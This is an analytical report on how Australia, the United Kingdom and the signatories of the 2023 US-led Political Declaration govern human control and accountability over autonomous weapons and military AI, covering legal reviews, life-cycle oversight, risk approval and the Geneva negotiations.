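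The Australian Human Rights Commission, a public body, told a parliamentary subcommittee that legal reviews of weapons were a critical safeguard but lacked transparency and accountability. It also listed the people who might be liable for an unlawful strike, from programmers and sellers to commanders and politicians, and feared that in practice none of them would be held liable. The subcommittee's findings are in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*.

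Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, took a different view, accepting that perhaps no individual would have the intent that criminal responsibility requires but saying that the state would then be responsible because it had decided to use the weapon. The subcommittee was persuaded that existing law, including the duty of legal review, was adequate. In 2015, however, a Senate committee had doubted that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons and recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate them.

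Liivoja is probably right that international law leaves someone accountable for the strike, but his argument concerns what happens afterwards. It does not require any official to review the design, trials, search area and orders together before the drone takes off, when that would do most good.

### A structure without a standard

Sanders's main criticism is that Australia's system lacks a legal standard for reviewers to judge the work at each stage. Many governments have published principles for the responsible use of military AI, and engineers have technical standards, such as a series by the IEEE, a professional body, on building ethics into design. She argues that the policy connecting the two is generally missing. Such a policy would provide a structure for applying the principles and a legal standard that engineers can measure performance against. Australia's nine stages provide only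 the structure.

Sanders contrasts an autonomous weapon with a bullet. Testers can count how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance, and reviewers can decide fairly easily whether that is good enough. For the drone, reviewers would have to decide how reliably its software must match a signal to the right kind of radar, and whether it can tell when to break off because something else has come within blast range. If it made two mistakes in every 100 attempts, one reviewer might accept that rate over empty desert but not near an airport, while another with the same report might reject it everywhere. IHL does not set an acceptable error rate. She says states have hardly explored how much legal risk to accept, even for ordinary weapons.

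A supporter of the Australian approach could defend the gap by arguing that no single figure would suit every weapon and place, but Sanders's proposal is more modest than that. She wants standards for particular uses, and an account of how the risk that officials accept at one stage affects the next. She also wants governments to decide which legal judgements depend so heavily on context that people have to make them in real time. Participants from government, academia and the defence industry agreed at a conference hosted by her university that the system now needed this kind of detail.

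Sanders also thinks the approach is too easy to comply with. It describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so officials understand it quickly and need few extra resources. An armed force could send an autonomous weapon through its usual offices, collect the usual signatures and declare the weapon under human control without anyone examining the problems that autonomy creates. By this test almost any well-organised military already has a system of control, so having one is not evidence that its autonomous weapons are safe. Sanders still calls the approach "a useful scaffold", which seems fair, since standards are easier to attach to a list of stages than to a slogan.

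### SafeGround's objection

SafeGround, an Australian group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, disagrees with the government about what the rules should be. Its *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, written before the CCW's 2021 Review Conference, argues that Australia has an ethical obligation to support a legally binding instrument. The instrument would prohibit weapons that target human beings and weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. The group found the Australian delegation's comments at the previous GGE meeting disappointing. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) blames the lack of a meaningful outcome in Geneva on a handful of states that abuse the consensus requirement.

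Australia says it will not deploy a weapon that it cannot use lawfully, so its system does exclude some weapons. But if a drone that hunted individual soldiers passed its trials and its legal review, the nine stages would give officials no reason to reject it. SafeGround would reject it because it targets people. Adding more stages cannot settle this disagreement, because the stages apply whatever law the government has accepted, and the disagreement is about what that law should be.

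For the same reason, the system of control is not itself an argument against a treaty. If Australia joined one, the prohibition would become part of the first stage, the legal and policy framework, and the engineers, reviewers and commanders in the later stages would apply it as they apply existing law. The case against a ban depends on the separate claim that existing law is sufficient, and the description of the nine stages does little to prove that claim.

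### The position in 2025 and 2026

*Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) covers military AI other than LAWS, which Australia prefers to discuss in the CCW. It describes "multi-layered control measures" for all defence technologies, including technical, legal and doctrinal measures. The government strongly recommends legal reviews and has hosted three annual expert workshops on them since 2023, in Sydney and Geneva. The submission does not use the term "system of control", although the defence department had told the parliamentary subcommittee that a "system of controls" covered all technologies, including autonomous weapons.

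The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers all AI for the department's use from research to decommissioning, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It requires layers of policies, processes, training and procedures at every stage, in proportion to the risk. Its most important new detail is that an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is accountable for an AI capability in its current stage and hands over to another official when the capability moves to the next, for example from purchase to service. The department must document the transfer, and the first officer must beforehand record and accept the risks and limitations and explain them to the second.

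This partly meets Sanders's demand for clearly defined responsibilities. An officer would have to sign for the drone's limitations before passing it on, so a known weakness with weather radars would be less likely to get lost between the trials and the crew. A weakness that nobody had noticed would still pass from one officer to the next. Each officer is accountable for the capability in its current stage and can look back at earlier decisions, but none is responsible for the whole sequence. Parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for the intelligence agencies, an Inspector-General provide outside oversight, mostly by examining the department as an institution.

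The settings require AI to perform reliably against "well-defined use cases", but the department does not specify how reliably, or list any judgement that a machine may never make. The Accountable Officer must ensure an appropriate "control model", the arrangement by which people exercise control while the system operates. The department's examples include a person in the loop, a person supervising, human-machine teams and teams of machines. The settings make human judgement central to lawful use, but they do not require a person to approve or supervise an attack.

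Demands for speed may be putting these stages under pressure. Sanders notes that a weapon may take decades to go from conception to deployment under the Australian scheme. *Aligning for advantage* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, instead recommends rapid design, testing and deployment of autonomous systems for all three services. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, a commentary on ASPI's site, The Strategist, warns that the build-up fits poorly with current governance arrangements. The first reason it gives is that several large programmes aim to shorten the time for decisions, including an air battle management system costing A$1.99–3.15 billion. Faster testing would leave reviewers with less evidence, and faster operations would leave commanders less time to notice what the tests had missed. If both happen, the early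 and late stages weaken together, and neither can make up for the other.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* describes a related danger at sea, where an autonomous system might misread a signal and escalate a confrontation faster than people can react. An inquiry might then be unable to establish whether the action was deliberate, accidental or caused by a system error, and after-action evaluation would provide little feedback for the designers.

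### Technology that starts outside the defence department

Sixteen months before it presented the nine stages, Australia raised a problem that does not fit them well. *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's opening statement to the GGE's first session, said that governments once led technological breakthroughs but private companies were now taking the lead. The delegation said civilian technology "may easily be converted for military use" and saw a risk that autonomous weapons technology would pass to non-state armed groups or irresponsible actors.

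For Australia's own purchases, the stages deal with part of this. Devitt and Copeland expect future military AI to depend increasingly on civilian research, and suggest that the department tell industry its legal and ethical requirements early, so that developers can remove risks before procurement begins. They describe a method for doing this, which government scientists and others developed but the government has not formally adopted. It would have contractors on larger, riskier programmes write a plan for managing legal and ethical risks. A company that builds the radar-hunting drone under contract could do that easily. A company that developed its signal-recognition software for air traffic control would have made the important design choices for other customers, before any officer asked about them. Devitt and Copeland cite a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people, which found that Australians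 trust companies least with AI, and defence organisations and research institutions most.

The department can still test what it buys, train its crews and restrict how they use it, and it may be right not to buy an unsuitable product. The 2026 settings call for a clear chain of custody for AI "within Defence", which leaves open what officials can find out about a product's history before it arrived. Supplier updates create a similar gap. Australia reviews weapons again after a material modification, but reviewers have to know that the software has changed before they can judge whether the change is material. Software sold for general use, including the models behind AI agents, makes both problems worse.

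The stages govern only Australia's own forces, so they do not address the spread of the technology to others. An armed group that converts a commercial drone has no legal adviser or trials team, and nobody reviews its attacks afterwards. In its 2025 submission, Australia separately called for strict controls on exports and transfers of military technology, and for states to share information and case studies so that they can also control items not on existing lists. Such controls work best on goods that officials can inspect or trace, but the Australian delegation had warned in 2017 that autonomous weapons technology, whether software or hardware, would have no traceable precursor materials.

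## The United Kingdom's context-appropriate human involvement, 2018–2026

The United Kingdom also spreads human control over a weapon's whole life, but unlike Australia it has stated a test that a weapon could fail. Since June 2022 the Ministry of Defence has held that any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" is unacceptable. British officials have explained in several documents which circumstances matter and who must approve a weapon, but they decide how much involvement is appropriate one weapon at a time.

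### Before the phrase, 2018–2021

Until 2022 the government worked with a much narrower idea. It described a fully autonomous weapon as a system "capable of understanding higher level command intent", meaning one that could grasp a commander's aim and work out how to achieve it. No army had such a machine, so a promise not to build one constrained the government little. The promise did not cover a munition that flies to a given area and dives on whatever its software classifies as a tank, because such a munition does not understand intent. *Shifting definitions* (2018), an analysis by the campaign group Article 36, criticises the ministry for having offered, until recently, little of substance on the boundaries of meaningful human control.

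In August 2018 the government gave the GGE a working paper on human-machine touchpoints. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* for that session lists it among the proposals to add stages to the chair's "sunrise" diagram. The stage it proposed was national policy, which makes ministers' decisions part of the life cycle. A government that forbids its army to buy weapons that seek out and attack people controls those weapons before an engineer starts work, though its decision is far removed from any attack.

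In 2020, campaigners seeking more detail wrote to the government in Article 36's *Moving towards detail and substance in autonomous weapons discussions*, asking for a paper on its concept of human control. The government submitted a paper that year on the human role in autonomous warfare, but said it should not be read as a formal statement of policy. The paper gave two reasons for keeping human control over force, to assign responsibility and to preserve dignity. Dignity, which campaigners also invoke, goes beyond compliance with the law. The UK Ministry of Defence made a milder commitment in the formal policy that followed, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), to treat everyone affected by military AI with respect, including the targets of military action.

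Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* (2020), which Amnesty International, Drone Wars UK and others also signed, welcomed both reasons. But the signatories worried that the British idea of control rested too heavily on research and development. They wanted battlefield duties to control where and for how long a weapon operates and to specify its targets. They also asked what humanitarian benefits the government expected from automating parts of targeting. By their account, the government's January 2021 reply offered only a general statement about supporting compliance with the law.

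The campaigners still saw some substance in the British position. In *UK policy on autonomous weapons*, Moyes (2020) found useful detail on human control scattered through the government's statements, but argued that the government obscured it by insisting that no new law was necessary.

### The test of June 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence published its new phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", alongside a wider strategy for AI in defence. It declined to rule out AI in weapons, and compared AI to electricity. People planning a large project start with what they want it to achieve, and engineers deal with electrical safety through design, manufacture and use. The ministry argued that limits set at the planning stage would risk being arbitrary and out of date. The comparison explains why the ministry favours a life-cycle view, but it is limited, because engineers know what a current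 will do in a wire, while the ministry itself lists unpredictable behaviour among the main difficulties of military AI.

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry set one firm condition, that human involvement must suit the context. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or set its operational parameters beforehand. The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. A rule that always required real-time supervision would leave that ship exposed. These defences are like the ship's gun in automatic mode. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, noted that air defence systems had protected British forces within set control parameters for decades.

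The British test differs from the GGE's characterisation of LAWS in the second option. Limits that an officer sets before launch do not take a weapon out of the GGE's category, but under the British policy suitable limits make the same weapon acceptable. The ministry uses the term "fully autonomous" only for weapons that operate without context-appropriate involvement. Forces News reports that the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers argued in the Commons that weapons should always be under direct human control, and that James Cartlidge, a defence minister, said the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. His answer did not address her point. It meant that every British weapon had the involvement the ministry considered appropriate, which could hardly turn out to be false because the ministry judges that itself.

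The 2022 policy is stronger than principle (c) in one respect. Its annex on LAWS opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", while the principle lets interaction happen at "various stages". Under the policy, the UK would have to justify a weapon with no human involvement after launch planning, even if its engineers had done excellent work.

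### What counts as context

The UK government's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* lists the relevant circumstances as the weapon's purpose, its environment (physical or digital), the threats it might meet, timing, the risk that the system behaves badly, the regulations that apply, "and so on".

Suppose the British Army has a munition that circles over a forest looking for rocket launchers. Its purpose might be to stop launchers that are shelling a town, or to wear down a retreating enemy. Trees hide launchers, and there may also be timber lorries in the forest. A launcher that fires and drives off within five minutes leaves little time for anyone to approve a strike. Scouts may have searched the forest an hour ago or last week, and the software may be good or bad at telling a launcher from a lorry. An officer who considered all this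 would be much better able to judge whether to use the munition and how closely to watch it.

The list does not specify whether each circumstance calls for more or less human involvement. A target that will disappear in five minutes could be a reason to let the munition strike without approval, or a reason to use something else. The government also does not name the presence of civilians, which most critics consider the most important circumstance, although "environment" surely includes it and IHL applies in any case.

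The government also requires authorised, qualified and experienced staff who use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the weapon does and its effects. "Influence" is the easiest of the three to satisfy, since an engineer who chose the training images has influenced every later strike. Directing or limiting a strike requires setting or changing the limits on the weapon.

The involvement has to result in "meaningful human control", enough to satisfy the government's policies, its ethical principles and IHL. The government has adopted the campaigners' phrase for the outcome and uses its own, "context-appropriate human involvement", for the means. The campaigners apply "meaningful human control" to the decision about a particular attack, but in the British usage a whole chain of work can add up to it. The government's wording is also sometimes looser. In its reply to the Lords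 committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, it maintained that meaningful human control "must always be considered" across the life cycle, which would allow officials to consider it and decide against it.

### Who decides what is appropriate

Within three months of the policy, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the ministry would elaborate on the phrase, so that officials and officers had guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) gives the reply of Baroness Goldie, who spoke for the ministry in the Lords. She said officials and military colleagues were exploring how to put the policy into practice, which would include elaborating on the concept further. On particular weapons, she pointed to legal reviews by serving military lawyers, the results of which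 go into the instructions for each system. A legal review can establish that a weapon can be used lawfully, but it gives a captain no guidance on whether to watch the munition over the forest or leave it alone.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, provided the elaboration two years later. It contains binding directions for all staff who develop or use AI. The latest edition, version 1.1, dates from November 2024, and the ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years.

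The ministry has not listed permitted weapons and considers such a list impossible, because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team which follows the rules will succeed. A proposal for a drone that hunts individual soldiers would therefore go forward for assessment, although AI that applies force gets special attention.

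The rules require project teams to explain their approach rather than giving them a list. For every agreed context of use, someone must state where human involvement happens and who is ultimately accountable. Teams must define the conditions in which the AI will operate and set performance targets. They must also limit its behaviour, for instance by area, time or function, so that they can measure the risk. Finally, they must analyse how people and the machine divide tasks, to ensure that humans remain in control of the system's effects.

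The severity of a project's ethical risk determines who approves it. Projects with the highest rating go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, such as the one that approves large investments, and the individual service or agency handles moderate and minor ones. But staff rate the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. A dangerous munition with extensive safeguards could therefore receive a modest rating and never reach a senior official, even though a senior official ought to question those safeguards.

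Each service and agency also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who sends the ministry's leadership a yearly assurance statement. When a system moves from development to operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk, much as under Australia's 2026 settings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the first of these statements, states that the officers make sure others have procedures for testing, certifying and assuring systems. They do not test or certify systems themselves, and are not responsible for assuring particular ones. The ministry described its work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage".

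The same report contains the ministry's most direct explanation of context-appropriate involvement. The ministry said the concept focuses on the human as the accountable actor, and that people need to intervene as far as their legal obligations require, given their part in developing, assuring or using the system. A tester's duties therefore differ from a commander's. This is clearer than the 2022 policy, but it largely reduces "appropriate" to what the law already requires, which is the subject of the disagreement in Geneva.

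Outsiders cannot see in detail how officials apply the test. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the method for rating ethical risk, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool that the government's defence laboratory helped to make.

The rules also cover commercial technology. If the army buys a civilian robot, staff must identify how military conditions differ from those its makers had in mind, and test how the differences affect its performance. The rules apply to language models in personnel systems and to AI that proposes courses of action to commanders, but they exempt common office tools where the risk is low. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that language models can produce believable errors that lead people into bad decisions. It also wants to work with suppliers on responsible development, which assumes that they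 know they are working for the military.

### What would fail

A weapon fairly clearly fails the British test if nobody supervises it and nobody limits what it may do, or if the people who launch it do not understand it. The government requires them to know, through training, how to use the system, what effect to expect, and that they remain accountable for that effect. If the forest munition gets new software that keeps it in the air for a day longer, crews who trained on the old version no longer meet that requirement.

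Moving the munition from the forest to the edge of a city would break the 2024 rules unless staff reassessed how people control it there. This improves on principle (c) and Australia's nine stages because an inspector could find the fault in the paperwork before launch, without having to prove an unlawful attack. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the rules also require commanders to take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

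The test is much less helpful when every document is in order. Suppose the crews are well trained, the lawyers have approved the munition, and an officer sends it to search a whole province for three days. It mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher once in fifty encounters. The officer has set its parameters, so there is human involvement, and the team has recorded where that involvement occurs. One group of officials might find this appropriate in a thinly populated province. Another might reject it because nobody can know on the first day what will be on the roads on the third. As far as anyone outside the ministry could tell, both groups would have applied the test correctly.

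The government's own account of the law suggests a stricter answer. The UK government's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022), a working paper from August of that year, states that proportionality requires the person who decides on an attack to appreciate its context and object before anyone can assess its legality. It adds that distinction requires the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement. An officer who releases the munition over a province for three days can hardly appreciate the context of a strike on the third day. If the ministry made these requirements part of its test, it would have to limit time and area. The 2022 policy does not draw that conclusion.

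### Who answers for the attack

Principle (b) of 2019 allowed two readings, and the United Kingdom takes the one on which earlier work must leave the person who decides on use able to answer for it. *UK Intervention*, a UK government statement to the GGE in 2023, described accountability measures at each step from concept to deployment, and said that once a weapon is in use, accountability rests with its trained operators and with commanders at every level. The UK's 2024 submission adds that the life-cycle approach should not be read as shifting accountability to developers, whose job is to meet a specification that lets the user rely on the weapon.

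This partly answers the worry that responsibility will spread until nobody has it. A commander is accountable, and the engineers, testers and instructors owe her a weapon whose effects she can foresee. But the colonel whose munition hits farm vehicles on the fourth day of a search that her ministry authorised also remains accountable under the British scheme. Whether that is fair depends on whether her superiors gave her an area and a period for which she could judge the effects. The appropriateness test should have protected her, so a weak test also hurts commanders, who answer for the result.

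### The case for flexibility

The British government defends its open wording on three grounds. The first is that weapons vary. A gun that fires at missiles for ten seconds and a munition that searches for hours need different kinds of human involvement, and a single rule would either forbid the gun or be too permissive for the munition. IHL is similarly open. It does not fix how many civilian deaths are excessive, and few lawyers think it could.

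The UK government's *Characterization of LAWS*, another 2023 statement, argued that definitions risk drawing "arbitrary lines" unrelated to compliance. It also argued that technology changes faster than treaties, so a text about today's systems could be obsolete almost as soon as it was written. It said the group should instead ask which characteristics make a weapon impossible to use lawfully, and which uses need conditions. The United Kingdom accepts that some weapons cannot be used lawfully.

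Ministers' remaining reason was strategic. They told the Lords committee that a treaty built on a definition of LAWS would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. They expected adversaries to be less responsible than the United Kingdom and its partners. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, they also promised to work with allies on norms and to hold states to account for unlawful uses. The argument against binding oneself while others stay free has some weight against a treaty, but it does not explain why the ministry could not publish more precise limits for its own forces, since it could change those limits at any time.

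In August 2022, two months after adopting its test, the government offered to help make the law more concrete. Its working paper proposed that the GGE write a manual on IHL and good practice, modelled on the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations. The outline followed the life cycle, with stages adapted from the 2018 diagram, and consisted mostly of questions, such as what failure rate is acceptable in a test, when a commander might want to abort, and where and to what degree human control must be present. Anyone applying the British test has to answer these questions. There was nothing wrong with asking other states to help answer them, but the manual did not exist when the test came into force.

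### Article 36's objection

Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* is a response to the 2022 policy by British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. They praised the ministry for recognising that there is a line machines should not cross, for treating ethics as well as law as relevant to it, and for dropping the old language about command intent. But they objected that the ministry had not said where the line was. "Context-appropriate human involvement", they wrote, "could mean almost anything", and the public had in effect to leave the matter to the military.

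They pointed out that the policy did not require control over how long a weapon operates or over how large an area, both of which a commander needs to know to judge its effects. They also noted that it did not require users to understand the target profile (the pattern that triggers the weapon to apply force) and gave no sign that firing automatically on people raised any special concern.

Later documents address some of the 2022 complaint. Time is now among the circumstances that shape the human role, and the 2024 rules name limits on area and time as ways to bound a system. Users must understand what effect to expect. But these are only examples and factors to consider, so a team may decide that another kind of limit is enough. The documents also leave the automatic targeting of people to case-by-case assessment. The complaint is out of date in its details, but it is still correct that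 the UK has set no fixed line.

Moyes, Article 36's managing director, sat on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, which advised on the 2022 principles. According to the ministry, however, the panel had no part in UK policy on LAWS.

His criticism later moved from wording to diplomacy. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, reported that 42 states, including fourteen NATO members, had declared the GGE's draft elements ready for formal negotiation in September 2025. The United Kingdom did not join them, although it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. He attributed its silence more to official anxiety than to policy. The government's belief that existing law is sufficient could be a more principled reason, but it had also said that it wanted the group to succeed.

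### The statement of September 2026

The British delegation gave its fullest account of control at the GGE's last session, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The British delegate supported the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Portugal had argued that morning that control must be inherently human. The British delegate said she understood the concern, but that human mechanisms are only one part of the wider set of controls that compliance with IHL may require. She considered it most important that human judgement remain in place to carry out the law's requirements.

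She also warned against concentrating on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle. The group had accepted that a life-cycle approach includes systems of governance, and a narrow focus would miss controls that support the lawful conduct of war. Some of these controls, such as training and orders, govern people, and others govern the weapon.

A person makes the judgement, and measures of control put it into effect. The delegate tied judgement to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to weigh the expected harm against the anticipated military advantage. Suppose an officer decides that destroying launchers in the forest during the next half hour is worth the likely harm. A boundary in the munition's software and a timer that ends its flight then limit the attack to what she decided, though neither is a human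 act at the moment of the strike. The delegate wanted the draft to introduce these measures where it first links control to judgement, and to give the details later.

This improves on the 2022 phrase because it gives "appropriate" measures a purpose, which is to keep the weapon within what somebody has judged. By that standard a boundary around the whole province is a poor measure, since nobody could have made a real judgement about everything inside it. Article 57 also obliges commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. That duty has little effect if no one can receive such information or act on it, and the British statement dealt only with the judgement made beforehand.

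The ICRC spoke next and agreed with much of this. Its representative said that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC wanted every measure in the draft to be mandatory but accepted that the details would vary. It also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. A rule can therefore require some limit on time and place without setting the same limit for every weapon, which weakens the British warning about arbitrary lines. The British delegate had discussed only the structure of the text, so she did not say whether the United Kingdom would accept the individual measures as a minimum.

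## The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, 2023

The United States developed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* outside the CCW's GGE, where one objector can block a text. Each government decided for itself whether to endorse it. The Declaration adds no legal obligations and covers much more than weapons.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is a commentary written for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. It explains that the Declaration's term "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems, software that combines intelligence from several sources, and programs for payroll, recruitment and promotion. Steene, who was a senior adviser on autonomous weapons policy at the US defence department, helped to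 develop the Declaration, but Jenks, who advised the Army's chief lawyer on the law of war, did not. They set out to promote the text, so their commentary is good evidence of what American officials meant by it and weaker evidence of how well it works.

Suppose an army has a program that analyses drone images and ranks suspected artillery positions, and a brigade commander chooses which ones to shell. Because she selects the targets, the program falls outside the GGE's characterisation of LAWS, but the Declaration applies to it in full. Covering such programs is the Declaration's main addition to the life-cycle view, since they can influence hundreds of strikes without firing anything themselves.

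### From twelve points to ten

The State Department unveiled the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. It was separate from, and more specific than, the general call to action that 57 government representatives, including China's, agreed on at the summit. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, describes the declaration as taking Pentagon and NATO policies on "responsible AI" and offering them to other states as twelve practices. The note quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots who called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. By the end of October the State Department had not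 announced any endorsing states.

The version that governments endorsed in November has ten measures. One of the provisions deleted from the United States' February proposal called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Its drafters gave up one of the few attempts by states to address AI in nuclear forces directly. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, still found few such initiatives two years later.

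Another deletion, of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", matters more for ordinary weapons. The phrase was in the February draft, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*, but in November the corresponding measure called only for relevant personnel to exercise "appropriate care". The measure on training still mentions judgement, but only as something that trained people will be able to exercise. The final text does not require a person to judge a particular attack, beyond what the law already requires.

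Smaller edits weakened the declaration in some respects and broadened it in others. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* gives the February wording on legal compliance, under which states would take "effective steps" to ensure that they "only" used military AI lawfully. The November wording has "appropriate steps" and no "only". This is weaker because a step can seem appropriate to the government taking it without being effective. The introduction became broader. The draft, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), referred there to IHL in armed conflict, while the final version holds all military use of AI to applicable international law, which would also cover surveillance in peacetime.

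Steene and Jenks go through the November text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning either deletion, so the reasons are uncertain. Governments that reject nuclear weapons, such as Austria's, may not have wanted to endorse a sentence about how other states should decide to use them. In Geneva, delegations had disagreed since 2019 over whether to write "human judgment", which the United States preferred, or "human control". The final Declaration contains neither phrase, which may have made it easier for both sides to sign.

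Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* gives her figure as 31, presumably because it leaves out the United States, and reports that 45 foreign governments had joined by the middle of the month. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47 on 22 November. By the first meeting of endorsing states on 19–20 March 2024, it had reached 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among the first to join. China was not, as Amber Wang noted in the South China Morning Post.

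### What a state would have to do

States that endorse the declaration agree to apply its measures at "relevant stages throughout the life cycle" of military AI. Six of its ten paragraphs describe most of the work this requires, and the artillery program shows what each would involve.

**Senior oversight.** The Declaration says senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The ministry would first have to decide that ranking targets belongs in this category, then have a general or a senior civil servant review the program before engineers build it and again before brigades receive it. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons as an example. They note that the paragraph covers development and deployment but not use, so it does not call for a senior official to review how a brigade uses the rankings in battle.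 An outsider could find out whether a ministry has published a review procedure, but not whether the official actually examined the program. The Declaration does not define "high-consequence", so a ministry could call the program a planning aid and skip the review.

**Documentation.** Under the Declaration, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their "relevant defense personnel" can understand and audit. If the army wrote the program, it would need to record which pictures the engineers used, who marked the guns in them, and why the engineers chose a given threshold for reporting a gun. If it bought the program, it would need a contract that gives its auditors access to the supplier's records. This is one of the easiest measures for a state's own inspectors to check, because they can ask for the list of data sources and see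 whether there is one. Steene and Jenks say the paragraph is not meant to let anyone outside a state's defence establishment do the same. It therefore gives a parliamentary committee or an allied government no right of access.

The Declaration says that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should be trained to understand what it can and cannot do well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments". Training should also reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. The brigade's staff might need to learn that the program mistakes irrigation pipes for gun barrels, and that it ranks positions by how sure it is, not by how dangerous the guns are. This measure comes closest to the moment of attack, because a commander who has learned about the pipes can ask for a second picture. Attendance records would not show whether she had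 learned this. An army could find out by adding false positions to an exercise and counting how many the staff reject, but the Declaration does not ask for that.

**Defined uses.** Under the Declaration, states should ensure that military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that engineers design it for them. For the program, a ministry might define the use as ranking suspected howitzers in open country from pictures less than an hour old. Steene and Jenks reason that a vaguer use makes unintended functions or results more likely, and that a precise use makes rigorous testing easier. An auditor could also compare the written use with the orders that brigades gave. But the Declaration sets no minimum level of precision, and a use as broad as "support for targeting" is also explicit. The measure also assumes a system built for a purpose, so it fits poorly with software designed for no fixed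 task.

Under the Declaration, states should put military AI through "appropriate and rigorous" testing of its safety, security and effectiveness, within its defined uses and across its whole life. Steene and Jenks argue that tests should be more rigorous where a failure could do more harm, so the artillery program needs harder tests than a payroll system. The ministry would test the artillery program before purchase, after each new version, and again when the enemy starts building wooden dummy guns. As with Australia's nine stages, no one has set an error rate that the program must beat, so an auditor could confirm that the tests took place but not that the results were good enough.

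The Declaration says that for AI that keeps learning or updating, states should use monitoring or similar processes to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. Suppose the program adjusts itself whenever the staff accept or reject a position, and its engineers built it never to list a gun beside a hospital. If tired officers accept everything for a month, the program may start to list such guns. The ministry would need technicians to run a fixed set of test pictures, including some of hospitals, every week, and someone with the authority to stop the learning when the results get worse. Steene and Jenks discuss only systems that learn while in use. The words "continuously updating" also seem to cover systems whose supplier sends new versions every few weeks, which may be the more common case for most armies.

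The Declaration says that states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failures. It mentions the ability to disengage or deactivate a system only as an example of how a state might respond to unintended behaviour, so a weapon that nobody can recall does not automatically fall short. Steene and Jenks add that safeguards can be built in at the design stage and operated by machines. They mention space rockets, which an automatic system can destroy faster than a person could. On that reading, the anti-tank munitions that delegates discussed in 2018, which destroy themselves if they find no target, could satisfy the measure although their crew cannot stop them. The artillery program is easy to switch off, provided that the staff can still plot positions by hand. A trials team can show that the switch works, but not that anyone would notice in time that the program had gone wrong.

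### An outside look at one government

The Declaration has no inspectors and no schedule for reports. Endorsing states promise to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each state decides what is appropriate. They also agreed to keep meeting, and in March 2024 they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. These groups can share good methods, but a military that neglects its testing is unlikely to disclose this to them.

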